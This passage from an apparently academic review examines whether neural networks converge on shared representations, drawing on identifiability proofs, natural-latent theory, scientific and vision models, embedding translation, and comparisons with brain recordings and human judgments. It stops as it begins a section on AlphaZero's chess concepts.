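Researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, two learners must end up with equivalent representations or concepts. These proofs assume that the learners make the same predictions or learn from the same data, so they can explain why networks agree without showing that the networks are right. Researchers have also varied networks' training, design or data to find out what the agreement depends on, but each experiment leaves some shared causes in place.

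### What follows from equal predictions

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) prove that two networks with identical predictions must, under certain conditions, have nearly the same representation. Their theorem covers networks that compute a vector *f*(*x*) for each input and keep a vector *g*(*y*) for each possible answer. The probability of an answer is

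*p*(*y* | *x*) = exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*)) / Σ exp(*f*(*x*)·*g*(*y*′))

where the sum runs over all possible answers *y*′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Standard image classifiers have this form, and so do language models such as GPT-2, whose possible answers are the tokens that could come next. In both cases, *f*(*x*) is the output of the last layer before the answer.

Suppose a second network, with vectors *f*\* and *g*\*, gives every answer the same probability as the first network does, for every input. For any two answers *a* and *b*, the ratio of their probabilities is then the same in both networks. The sums cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

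(*g*(*a*) − *g*(*b*))·*f*(*x*) = (*g*\*(*a*) − *g*\*(*b*))·*f*\*(*x*)

If the vectors have *M* entries, we can choose *M* pairs of answers and write the differences between their vectors as the columns of two square matrices, *L* and *L*\*. The *M* equations become

*L*ᵀ*f*(*x*) = *L*\*ᵀ*f*\*(*x*)

and if both matrices are invertible,

*f*(*x*) = *A* *f*\*(*x*), where *A* = (*L*ᵀ)⁻¹*L*\*ᵀ

The matrix *A* does not depend on *x*, so a single linear transformation turns one network's representation of every input into the other's.

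Suppose each vector has only one entry, with *g*(dog) = 1 and *g*(wolf) = 0 in the first network, and *f* = 2 for a photograph of a beagle. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of "dog" and "wolf" is then 2. If the second network has *g*\*(dog) = 0.5 and *g*\*(wolf) = 0, it can match this only if *f*\* is 4. By the same reasoning, *f*\* must be twice *f* for every other photograph.

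The matrices are invertible only if the answers are diverse enough, which requires at least *M* + 1 of them. GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors of roughly a thousand entries, but a classifier with ten categories and 2,048 entries in its last layer does not.

The conclusion is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis in that it does not imply the agreement on all distances that Shi and colleagues place at the top of their ranking. A linear transformation can stretch some directions more than others, so two networks that satisfy the theorem could still have a low CKA and different nearest neighbors.

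The theorem also contains no reference to the world. It assumes that the two networks assign equal probabilities, and the usual reason to expect this is that both fit the same data. Two language models trained on the physics of 1850 would agree about the aether for the same reason that two models trained on modern textbooks would agree about electrons. Roeder and colleagues similarly warn that networks may learn biased representations that are fixed for a particular dataset and task, and that the bias could look objective because retraining reproduces it.

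Their experiments broadly fit the theorem. In one, they gave networks a patch from the top half of a CIFAR-10 photograph and trained them to pick out the matching patch from the bottom half. The networks' representations came closer to being linear transformations of one another with longer training, more data and more hidden units. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers corresponded to one another more closely than three earlier layers did. The theorem covers only the last layer, whereas evidence for convergence often comes from earlier ones.

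### Nearly equal predictions are not enough

Real networks never make exactly the same predictions. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove that networks can make almost identical predictions and still have very different representations.

This is possible because Roeder and colleagues' proof uses the ratio between any two answers, including very unlikely ones. Suppose two networks are both 99.98 percent sure that a photograph shows a truck. One gives most of the remaining 0.02 percent to "car" and the other gives most of it to "ship". Their ratios of "car" to "ship" are very different, but this has almost no effect on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of how far apart two sets of predictions are, because KL divergence weights each answer by its probability.

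Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of networks that arrange the same clusters of inputs differently. They then lengthened the answer vectors, which makes both networks more confident. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the KL divergence between their output distributions fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The average correlation found by CCA, which ignores all invertible linear transformations, never exceeded 0.001.

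They found a similar rearrangement in two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. In one, the cluster of trucks lay between cars and ships, and in the other it lay between cars and horses. The networks had almost the same test error, but their average CCA correlation was only 0.55. This is weaker evidence than the constructed pairs because the networks' predictions were not close (the KL divergence was 1.13). The team had also limited each representation to two numbers, which restricts how ten categories can be placed next to each other. Still, the example shows that equally accurate networks can organize their categories differently.

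Nielsen and colleagues also define a stricter distance between predictions, which counts differences in the log-probabilities of unlikely answers. They prove that networks close by this measure must have similar representations. On an artificial task, wider networks were closer to each other by this measure and had more similar representations. This supports the suggestion by Huh and colleagues that greater capacity makes networks' representations more similar, although the widest network had only 256 units per layer.

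*An Information-Geometric View of the Platonic Hypothesis* argues that more data has the same effect. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every setting of its weights. After each example, it multiplies each setting's probability by the probability that setting gave to the example. If one setting gives each example a probability 1 percent higher than another setting does, the odds in its favor grow about 21,000-fold after 1,000 examples. With enough data, almost all the probability ends up on the settings that best match the distribution of the data, which statisticians call posterior concentration. Two designs flexible enough to match that distribution will then learn the same function, and the paper concludes that their representations will align.

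The same paper proves a "disunion theorem," which states that designs that differ in what they can approximate learn different representations, and that the separation grows exponentially with the amount of data. More data therefore makes networks' representations more alike only if the networks have enough capacity, and it can make the representations of unequal networks less alike.

The argument describes an ideal learner, but ordinary training produces a single set of weights. Inferring that learners share a representation because they compute the same function also requires conditions like those of Roeder and colleagues. Above all, the learners converge on the distribution of their data, including any bias in what people chose to record.

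Low error may not produce alignment even in a simple setting. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) solves an idealized mathematical model in which two networks can align perfectly, but finds that most of the lowest-error solutions are not aligned. Agreement in that model must therefore depend partly on the training method, which selects among equally good solutions.

Balestriero and LeCun's theorem, which states that networks trained on pairs of views of a scene agree up to a rotation, has a different gap. *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* points out that if both views in every pair show the same state of the world, each state is related only to itself. The pairs then contain no information about which states resemble each other, and the theorem's condition for a unique solution fails. The paper adds that the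 experiments meant to support the theorem don't satisfy its assumptions.

### Concepts that translate between learners

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when one learner can express its concepts in terms of another's. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a learner does not observe but uses to explain what it observes. In their setup, two learners observe the same two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, and assign the same probabilities to everything they might see there, but their latent variables may be completely different.

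A latent variable Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation**: once we know Λ, *X*₁ gives no further information about *X*₂. In symbols, *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | Λ) = *P*(*X*₁ | Λ) *P*(*X*₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy**: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone. In symbols, *H*(Λ | *X*₁) = *H*(Λ | *X*₂) = 0, where *H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits.

Temperature is a good example. In a gas at equilibrium, measuring either of two well-separated portions gives the temperature of both. Once we know the temperature, we learn practically nothing more about one portion from the motion of the molecules in the other.

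Wentworth and Lorell prove that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines any variable that meets the redundancy condition. The mediating variable must contain all the information that *X*₁ and *X*₂ share, and a redundant variable contains only information they share. So if one learner's concept is natural, it is a function of whatever concept the other learner uses to explain the connection between *X*₁ and *X*₂.

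They also prove that only natural concepts have this guarantee. The second learner could use *X*₁ itself as its latent variable, because once *X*₁ is known, it gives no further information about *X*₂. The learner could also use *X*₂. A concept that is guaranteed to translate must therefore be computable from either one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Their worked example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely at the start. Someone tosses it 1,000 times, then another 1,000. One learner uses the bias as its concept, which mediates exactly because the two batches are independent once the bias is known. Another learner uses only which side came up more often in the first batch. This concept is approximately redundant because the second batch nearly always has the same majority. The exceptions occur mostly when the bias is within about 0.03 of one half,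 which covers 6 percent of the range. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss.

The theorem then guarantees that the bias determines the majority to within twice that figure, about 0.12 bits. The second learner's concept therefore translates into the first learner's. The reverse translation fails, because knowing heads was more common does not reveal whether the bias is 0.6 or 0.9. The majority also fails to mediate between the batches, since the exact number of heads in one still helps to predict the number in the other. The bias comes close to meeting both conditions, because each batch gives nearly the same estimate of it.

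This result helps a realist more than linear identifiability does, because it identifies which concepts learners should share. They are quantities that a learner could infer from any one of several separate parts of the world. Whether a quantity qualifies depends on the structure of the data, not the design of the network. Wentworth and Lorell also apply the result to science. If an old theory's concept is natural, any later theory that makes the same predictions about the relevant parts of the world, and fully explains the connection between them, must be able to express that concept. Convergent realists expect later theories to preserve what earlier ones got right, and the result gives a precise condition under which part of a theory must be preserved.

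The theorem assumes a good deal of agreement, since the learners must already make the same predictions and divide what they observe into the same parts. A person and a bat might not divide it the same way. Natural latents may not exist for a given pair of observations, and the theorem does not show that networks find them when they exist. Wentworth and Lorell offer only an informal argument that learners with limited capacity will tend to use them. The translation can also be arbitrarily complicated, so two networks could have fully translatable concepts and still have a low similarity score.

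A natural latent doesn't have to be something real, either. If two books about a dragon are based on the same legend, a reader can infer the legend from either book, and the legend may explain everything the books have in common. Two learners that read them would have concepts of the dragon that could be translated into each other.

### Networks that have learned nothing

An untrained network has a design and random weights, so it can't have learned anything about the world. Yet Usama and Chang found that untrained language models had a higher CKA than trained ones (0.864 vs. 0.612). Width alone could produce such a high CKA, but it can't explain why untrained models also had higher neighbor overlap (0.592 vs. 0.435). With five neighbors and 800 problems, unrelated networks would have an overlap below 0.01, so the untrained networks had something in common.

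Usama and Chang conclude that training makes networks' representations less similar, and that the remaining agreement comes from shared design and data. Their scores fit the first conclusion, but the second does not follow. Untrained networks probably agree because layers of random weights roughly preserve similarities already in the input. Two problems that use many of the same words will get similar vectors in almost any network. Trained networks might instead agree because they represent the problems' meanings in similar ways. In that case, the two scores would reflect different kinds of agreement, and the trained networks' 0.612 would not be what remains of the untrained networks' 0.864.

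The control does show that a high score is not evidence of learning. Researchers could compare trained networks with untrained ones to find out how much of the agreement between trained networks comes from their design. If design explained most of the agreement, these mixed pairs should be nearly as similar as trained pairs. Evidence from stitching suggests that trained and untrained networks would differ in important ways, since Bansal and colleagues got poor results when they used the early layers of an untrained network.

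Usama and Chang also split each trained network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the final answer would be correct. The average CKA between networks was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. The drop was larger than 0.40 in 89 of 91 pairs. They interpret this to mean that the networks encode problems similarly but work out answers differently.

A proposed explanation for why models are more alike on problems most of them fail is that attention spreads more evenly over the words in those problems, so each network computes something closer to a plain average of its input. An untrained network probably does much the same. The evidence is a moderate correlation (about 0.43 on average) in six models, which does not establish a cause, but two other results fit the explanation. Average CKA was higher when two models gave different answers (0.951) than when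 they gave the same answer (0.906). And in four models without instruction tuning (later training to follow requests), CKA was 0.962 on problems that none of them solved and 0.827 on problems that all of them solved.

Usama and Chang's further claim, that networks share information about correctness but barely use it, is weaker. They trained a classifier to predict from one model's representation whether that model would answer correctly, then applied it to other models. The transferred classifier was right 66 percent of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9 percent of the time. Removing the relevant directions changed only 1.5 to 5.5 percent of answers, which they took as evidence that the networks barely use the shared information, but there was little shared information to use.

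### Molecules, materials and proteins

Models of chemistry are a harder test of the shared-origins explanation than models of photographs and captions, because the positions of atoms don't depend on what people can see. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models. Some take a molecule as input in the form of a string of letters, and others take the 3D positions of its atoms. The rest included protein models and a few general language models.

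On small molecules, models that read strings aligned with models that use atomic positions. Their scores, on a version of CKA that counts only near neighbors, were higher than any Huh and colleagues had found between language and vision. Protein sequence models aligned with protein structure models almost twice as closely as the best string and position pairs did on small molecules. The small molecules in this test were close to their lowest-energy shapes, so a string contained most of the relevant information about how the atoms were arranged. This fits the view that alignment depends on how much information two inputs share.

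Among models of materials, those that predicted energies more accurately were also more similar to the most accurate one, UMA Medium. A realist would expect this, but training data could explain part of it. The test materials came from OMat24, a dataset that was part of UMA Medium's training data. Another model trained on OMat24 would probably predict those energies better and also resemble UMA Medium more. However, the trend also appeared within families of models that share a design and a training set, so this explanation does not apply there.

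Edamadaka and colleagues then separated the effects of data and design. On materials like those in the training data, models trained on the same collection were more alike than models with the same design. For example, a model with the eSEN design trained on OMat24 was closer to a model with a different design trained on OMat24 than to an eSEN model trained on a different collection. Weak models differed from one another.

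Large molecules unlike the training data gave the opposite result. Nearly all the models predicted these molecules' energies poorly, yet the models' representations contained almost the same information. The models now grouped by design instead of training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that the models fell back on representations lacking the features needed to describe such molecules. Like the untrained language models, these networks agreed in a case where they had learned little of use. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that alignment depends on the inputs used for the comparison as well as on the networks.

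MACE-OFF was an exception to the trend, since it predicted the energies of small molecules well but was not closely aligned with the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suggest that it learned a solution that works only for a narrow range of molecules, and a model from the main group did do much better on a more varied benchmark. They may be right, but they also propose alignment with other successful models as a test of whether a model is general, and an accurate model with an original representation would fail that test.

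The materials models also share a source for the energies they learned to predict. These energies were calculated rather than measured, using density functional theory, an approximate method for calculating the behavior of electrons. Nearly all came from closely related versions of one approximation, PBE. Networks that reproduced PBE energies perfectly would also reproduce its errors. The study makes it unlikely that human senses explain all convergence, but the models may have converged partly on a human theory of matter.

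### Galaxies and simulated worlds

In astronomy, researchers can pair two inputs because they come from the same object in the sky, so no one has to write a caption. In *The Platonic Universe*, Duraphe, Smith and colleagues used images from three telescope surveys together with spectra, which record how much light an object gives off at each wavelength. They measured neighbor overlap and found that alignment generally increased with model size. A fuller version by Smith, Sourav and colleagues (2025), also called *The Platonic Universe*, tested eleven families of models with roughly ten million to ten billion parameters. Its results favored the Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks agree about neighborhoods, over the stricter Platonic one.

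The study rules out captions as the source of the agreement, and people cannot see a spectrum directly. But many of the models were general-purpose vision models with no further training on astronomy, so they still shared designs and everyday training images. The networks might also place two pictures of a galaxy among similar neighbors just because the galaxy looks large and bright in both, even if neither network represents how far away it is or how quickly it forms stars. *Shared Geometry Is Not Shared Physics* (2026), a follow-up on the same data, makes this distinction in its title.

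*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that predict how a scene will change. Each combined a vision network with fixed weights and a predictor trained to forecast that network's output for the next frame from earlier frames and actions. The team used four kinds of vision network and five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze and moving a rope. They measured how closely each predictor matched the one in the model that planned best on average, which used a small DINOv2 network.

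Predictors built on two other transformers, SigLIP and MAE, grew more similar to this reference during training in most tasks. The vision networks were already somewhat similar, so the team checked whether the predictors had merely inherited that similarity. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less alike than the vision networks they were built on. By the tenth pass, their similarity had often risen again, though they generally hadn't become more like their own vision networks. Learning to predict the same events therefore seems to have produced some new agreement.

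The predictor built on a ResNet, the only vision network that was not a transformer, remained dissimilar to the others. Li, Ma and colleagues attribute this to its design, but it was also the worst planner in most of the tasks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of design from that of planning ability. Elsewhere, planning ability and similarity did not go together. In one maze, the larger DINOv2 models planned worse than MAE and SigLIP but were more similar to the reference.

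The team also joined the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another. In the easier maze, these hybrids reached their goal 72 to 90 percent of the time. In a harder task with a wall, hybrids of DINOv2 and SigLIP succeeded in up to 64 percent of attempts. Hybrids that began with MAE layers almost never succeeded there, although MAE's own predictor did more than half the time. The maps joining the layers were small nonlinear networks, which can compensate for differences better than the affine maps usually used in stitching.

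All the predictors had the same design and training goal, and they learned from the same simulated events. The study therefore shows that different vision networks can lead to similar predictors when almost everything else is the same. It does not show whether predictors would also converge if they had different designs or learned from different events.

### Translation without paired examples

If two networks arrange texts in the same way, we should be able to match their representations by shape alone, as one can line up two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, did this with embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. They took vectors for a million passages from one model and for a million different passages from another, with no information about which vectors corresponded.

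The team trained a translator to meet several requirements at once. A second network had to be unable to tell translated vectors from genuine vectors of the target model. Translating a vector to the target model's space and back had to return roughly the original, and the translation had to preserve similarities between vectors. When the team dropped any of the requirements they tested in this way, the translator stopped finding correct matches.

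To test the translator, they translated a passage's vector and looked for the closest match among the target model's vectors for 8,192 passages. Across pairs of five text models, the closest match was the right passage 82 to 100 percent of the time. The translator had no matched pairs of vectors to learn from, so this is strong evidence that the models share detailed relations.

Some of the success reflects a shared origin, since three of the five models are built on the same earlier model, BERT. For pairs among these three, matching the untranslated vectors already gave the right answer at least 99 percent of the time. The other pairs are more informative because matching their untranslated vectors did no better than chance.

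The translators also did worse on text unlike the Wikipedia-based questions and answers the team had trained them on. Most still worked well on tweets, but on medical records, translators between models built on different earlier models found the right match only 1 to 60 percent of the time. Even the lowest of these scores was far above chance, so part of the correspondence carried over. With CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, accuracy ranged from about zero to 72 percent.

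Jha and colleagues' "strong" Platonic hypothesis is narrower than the original in one way, because it covers only networks with the same training objective and modality, though their data and design may differ. The text models in their experiment all learned from human writing, and the translator learned from two samples of the same kind of passage. The experiment therefore rules out paired examples as the source of the match, but not shared tasks or shared human data.

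*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* describes a similar experiment across modalities, in which Schnaus and colleagues matched image categories to words using only the relations within each network. With ten categories, they could get every match right. A classifier built this way, without paired images and words, labelled 51.1 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10 percent for guessing. A shared modality can't explain that result, but people chose the ten categories, took the photographs and wrote the text.

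## Do networks converge on what people and brains represent?

Step 3 of the argument from convergence requires people to track the same structure as networks. Huh and colleagues defend this step only briefly. They argue that brains and machines face the same problem of extracting the structure in images, text and sounds, and that evolution shaped human vision for tasks that engineers also train networks to do, such as detecting objects. This reasoning supports the shared-tasks explanation at least as well as the realist one. The better evidence comes from brain recordings and people's judgments about which things are alike, and it is mixed.

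### Comparing a network with a brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and tracks changes in blood oxygen in each. Magnetoencephalography (MEG) records magnetic fields outside the head. It locates brain activity less precisely than fMRI but tracks it much faster. With either method, researchers show people the same pictures they give a network, so each picture produces one list of numbers from the brain and another from the network.

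The usual comparison is a fitted prediction. Let *X* hold the network's vectors, with one row per picture, and let *Y* hold the brain's responses. Researchers look for the table of weights *W* that minimizes

‖*Y* − *XW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖²

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes large weights, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Researchers fit the weights on some of the pictures, use those weights to predict the responses to the rest, and report the correlation between predicted and actual responses.

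RSA only correlates the network's table of distances with the brain's, without any fitting. The two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose a network represents each photograph with two numbers, one for brightness and one for whether it shows an animal, while a brain region responds only to animals.

| Photograph | Network: brightness | Network: animal | Brain region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beagle, dark | 0 | 1 | 1 |
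| Wolf, bright | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire engine, dark | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ambulance, bright | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A fitted prediction can match the region perfectly by putting all the weight on the second number and none on brightness. The RSA score is still exactly 0, because brightness dominates the network's distances. RSA can also overstate similarity. If every animal in a collection stood on grass, a network that detected only green would have a table of distances much like the region's.

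Recordings also vary when the picture stays the same. We can write a voxel's response as *s* + *e*, where *s* depends on the picture and *e* is random noise. If two recordings of the same pictures correlate at ρ, then ρ is the share of the variance that comes from *s*. Even a perfect prediction of *s* would correlate with a single recording at only √ρ, the noise ceiling. With ρ = 0.36 the ceiling is 0.6, so a network that scores 0.3 reaches half the ceiling. For similarity judgments, the ceiling depends on how often people agree with one another. Bosch and colleagues point out that networks rarely reach the ceiling in recent studies, so the networks miss something that people have in common.

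### Where networks agree, do they resemble brains?

If networks and brains are converging on the same representations, networks should match brains best where they match one another. Hosseini, Casto and colleagues (2024), in *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this by sorting sentences and images by how similarly different networks represented them. The networks differed most from human brains on the items they represented differently from one another. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that networks resemble brains because high-performing networks and brains have converged on the same representations.

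In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) object that the method's result for a picture depends on which other pictures are in the set. They rotated many networks' representations onto a common average, then measured how close together the networks placed each new picture. The representations were closest for clear, typical examples of a category and furthest apart for cluttered or ambiguous pictures. This held for very different kinds of trained networks, but not for untrained ones.

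Saha and colleagues then applied the method to fMRI recordings from four people. The pictures the brains agreed on were mostly different from the ones networks agreed on, even in higher visual areas. Agreement between networks also didn't depend on how easily people could remember, name or recognize a picture. These results don't contradict those of Hosseini and colleagues, who compared networks with brains rather than brains with each other. The scores for single pictures may also be unreliable, because they come from four noisy sets of recordings. But if every good learner found the same representation for some pictures, the pictures brains agree on should probably be the ones networks agree on.

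Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which parts of a network's representation the brain shares. They split each layer into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the network's responses vary along them. Each direction *d* received two scores:

universality(*d*) = median of *r*(*d*, *m*) over all other networks *m*

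brain similarity(*d*) = mean of *r*(*d*, *n*) over all people *n*

Here *r* measures how well a fitted model predicts the values along that direction from another network's activity or from a person's fMRI responses. Eight people and all the networks were given the same 872 photographs. The last two columns below show how strongly the network and fMRI scores correlate, before and after controlling for a direction's rank by variance.

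| How the networks differed | Networks | Directions | Correlation | After control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 20 | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Design | 19 | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Training task | 9 | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Random start, untrained | 20 | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Most directions were specific to one network, and the brain data did not predict them. A small minority scored high on both universality and similarity to the brain. The correlation between these two measures was highest in untrained networks, but training made the most universal directions much more brain-like. In late layers, the universal directions grouped pictures of people, animals, food and sports. Their RSA with the pictures' captions was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the least universal directions.

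When Chen and Bonner reduced each trained network to its five or ten most universal directions, the network's RSA score with the brain rose slightly. This is good evidence that design and training task do not explain the resemblance. It is weaker evidence that training data do not explain it, because nearly all the networks learned from ordinary photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on separate collections of objects, faces and places still shared brain-like directions, but people took all those photographs too. Chen and Bonner also warn that universality depends on which networks are compared, since networks trained only to count red pixels would all share a useless feature.

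*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that people's brains share a visual code that extends across thousands of dimensions, most of which vary too little for traditional methods to detect. A network might therefore get a high RSA score by matching only the five or ten strongest dimensions and missing the rest.

A larger study, *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Mahner, Roth and colleagues, 2026), also compared networks with monkeys. It described each of 162 vision models with 50 dimensions, computed from the model's similarity matrix for 22,248 photographs. Models whose dimensions recurred more often in other models better predicted activity in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques, an area involved in recognizing objects (correlation 0.74). Macaques did not take the photographs or write the labels, so this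 result is harder to attribute to human-made data. But macaque vision is similar to ours, so the result can't show that the shared dimensions are free of the biases of primate eyes.

The same models also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). Still, Mahner and colleagues call the convergence "far from complete". The highest universality score was 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, and dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its similarity matrix as universal dimensions did.

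### Model size, training and the choice of pictures

Most comparisons use ready-made networks that differ in many ways at once. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) instead trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns without labels. They varied the model's size, the length of training and the kind of images it was trained on, and compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four.

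Training raised the average correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses from 0.03 to 0.09, and the correlation reached 0.45 in the best-predicted voxel. These figures are not corrected for noise, which partly explains why they fall short of a perfect correlation. Larger models did consistently but only slightly better. A model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 0.107, about 11% higher than the 0.096 scored by a model with 21 million. Most of that gain came in higher brain areas rather than early visual areas.

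To test the effect of data, the team trained three identical networks on 10 million images each, one on ordinary photographs, one on satellite images and one on microscope images of cells. All three networks became more brain-like with training. This favors the realist, because hardly anyone grows up seeing cells or satellite views of cities. However, the network trained on ordinary photographs matched the brain best, even in the primary visual cortex, which handles simple features such as edges. That fits the shared-origins explanation and the Umwelt representation hypothesis.

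The networks also came to resemble different parts of the brain in a regular order, matching the early visual areas first and the prefrontal cortex last. The time a network needed to reach half its final score for a brain area correlated at 0.88 with how much that area expands between infancy and adulthood. Raugel and colleagues suggest that training might serve as a rough model of how the brain matures. An order of this kind would also appear if some features were harder for any system to learn, an explanation a realist could readily accept.

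In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 fMRI studies published since 2023. They reasoned that if language models and brains both converge on reality, larger and more capable models should match brains better. Several studies found this, including one by Antonello and colleagues in which accuracy in predicting brain activity rose with the logarithm of model size. López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the Platonic hypothesis.

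That conclusion seems generous, given two of the studies they review. Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and vector length. Once they controlled for vector length, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Longer vectors give a fitted prediction more numbers to work with, so bigger models can appear more brain-like without having learned more. Another study found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a developing child, matched the brain almost as well as models trained on billions. This suggests that models acquire what they share with the brain early and later improvements add little.

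The evidence on broader training is also mixed. One study of 25 models found that training them to follow many kinds of instructions improved their match with the brain by 6 percent on average. Another found no significant benefit after controlling for model size.

### Where people and networks part

Better performance does not reliably make vision networks more human-like either. Among the models that Mahner and colleagues studied, universality had almost no correlation with ImageNet accuracy (−0.04) or model size (0.08). Yet higher universality went with a better match to monkeys and people. This is a problem for the argument from convergence, which relies on networks becoming more alike because they become more competent.

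Networks can also classify pictures correctly by relying on different properties than people do. Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96 percent of the time. A ResNet trained on ImageNet did so about 22 percent of the time. This preference depends on the training data. The same architecture chose the shape 81 percent of the time after training on pictures with scrambled textures. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture nearly always indicate the same object, so a network can do well with either, and its agreement with people on those photographs can't show that both rely on the same property.

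Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, looked for such differences without guessing in advance what they were. As in the stricter stitching test of Athanasiadis and colleagues, they adjusted random noise until a chosen stage of a network responded to it almost exactly as it did to a real picture. All later stages then respond alike too, so the network assigns both inputs to the same category. They call these inputs model metamers, after the physically different lights that look the same color to people. If the network ignores only differences that people also ignore, people should recognize the metamer as the same kind of thing as the picture.

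In two experiments with about 20 people each, participants sorted metamers from ten vision networks into 16 categories. They did well with metamers from early stages but did little better than guessing with those from the latest stages, many of which look like noise. The result was similar when 20 people tried to identify spoken words in metamers from speech networks. Metamers from networks trained without labels were also hard to recognize, as were those from the network that then ranked first on a public benchmark for predicting brain responses. Changes to training and design made metamers easier to recognize, but never as easy as natural pictures or sounds.

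Other networks often failed to recognize the metamers too, and their success predicted how well people would do. Each network therefore seems insensitive to some differences that people and other networks detect, which counts against convergence among networks as well. A realist could fairly reply that the hypothesis concerns natural inputs, and nobody meets these patterns outside a laboratory. But then the agreement may not extend beyond the kinds of input on which the systems learned. *MAME* (2026), which uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, reports somewhat different results, with closer alignment on high-level features than on low-level ones.

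People and networks also differ in how they arrange categories. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) asked people and vision models to pick the odd one out of three pictures. Each triplet tested a broad distinction between very different categories, a fine distinction within one category, or the boundary between categories. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

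| Kind of triplet | Agreement among people | Models before alignment | Models after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad distinctions | 62% | 36 to 57% | 66 to 69% |
| Fine distinctions | 66% | 46 to 63% | 59 to 63% |
| Category boundary | 89% | 70 to 94% | up to 93% |

Models can exceed the agreement among people because they are scored against the majority's choice, which is more stable than one person's. Before alignment, one classifier placed lizards near plants and fruit with similar textures, colors or backgrounds. Language training did not remove the problem. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, since superseded, roughly matched or slightly outperformed the better vision models.

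To align the models, Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a linear transformation that made one model's similarities match human judgments. They used this "teacher" to label many new triplets and trained the other models to reproduce its answers. Afterward, the models represented lizards as more similar to other animals. The models also became more like one another, but only because they all learned from the same human judgments.

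Ordinary training, then, did not lead these models to the broad categories people use, so step 3 fails for that part of human knowledge. But a linear transformation was enough to create the teacher, so its representation already contained much of the necessary information, though that information had too little influence on distances. The aligned models were also more accurate in 32 of 40 cases when learning categories from one example each, and all of them were more accurate on photographs that networks usually misclassify. The human arrangement is therefore useful, as a realist would expect if it reflects real divisions among things. But people chose the categories in those tests, so it may be useful only for sorting the world as people do.

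### Can flexible fitting explain the resemblance?

Bosch and colleagues note that models with drastically different designs and training predict brain data about equally well, especially when researchers allow a flexible mapping between model and brain. In the table of four photographs, for example, the network mostly represented brightness, yet a fitted prediction made it look identical to a region that responds only to animals. Real layers often have thousands of numbers, so many different networks can yield a weighted sum that tracks a given voxel's activity. A high score therefore shows that the network contains the information, but not that it organizes pictures as the brain does.

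Testing a fit on new pictures prevents it from succeeding by memorizing noise, but not from picking out a minor direction and ignoring everything else.

Flexible fitting can't account for the whole resemblance. Chen and Bonner repeated their analysis by matching directions one to one, without reweighting them, and found the same pattern of universality and brain similarity. Their result with five or ten directions also used RSA, which has no weights to adjust. Mahner and colleagues predicted people's odd-one-out choices directly from the models' similarities. The more universal half of each model's dimensions predicted 42 percent of choices correctly and the other half 37 percent, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But on a similar set of triplets, disagreement among people limits any model to about 67 percent, so the resemblance that remains without fitting is modest.

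Some fitted mappings do recover relations that people recognize. Saha and colleagues used 800 captioned pictures to rotate separately trained vision and language models into a common space. On other pictures, similarity in that space had a rank correlation of 0.54 with people's ratings of how well a caption fits, compared with 0.57 for CLIP. A rotation has much less freedom than a fitted prediction. This result and the earlier finding that language models partly reproduce the similarities people see between colors are some of the better evidence for step 3. That evidence again depends on text that people wrote and pictures that people took.

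### Chess concepts people had, and some they lacked

In chess, a network that learned without human examples can be compared with people. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned the game by playing against itself, given only the rules. It chooses moves with a neural network that evaluates positions and a search that looks ahead.

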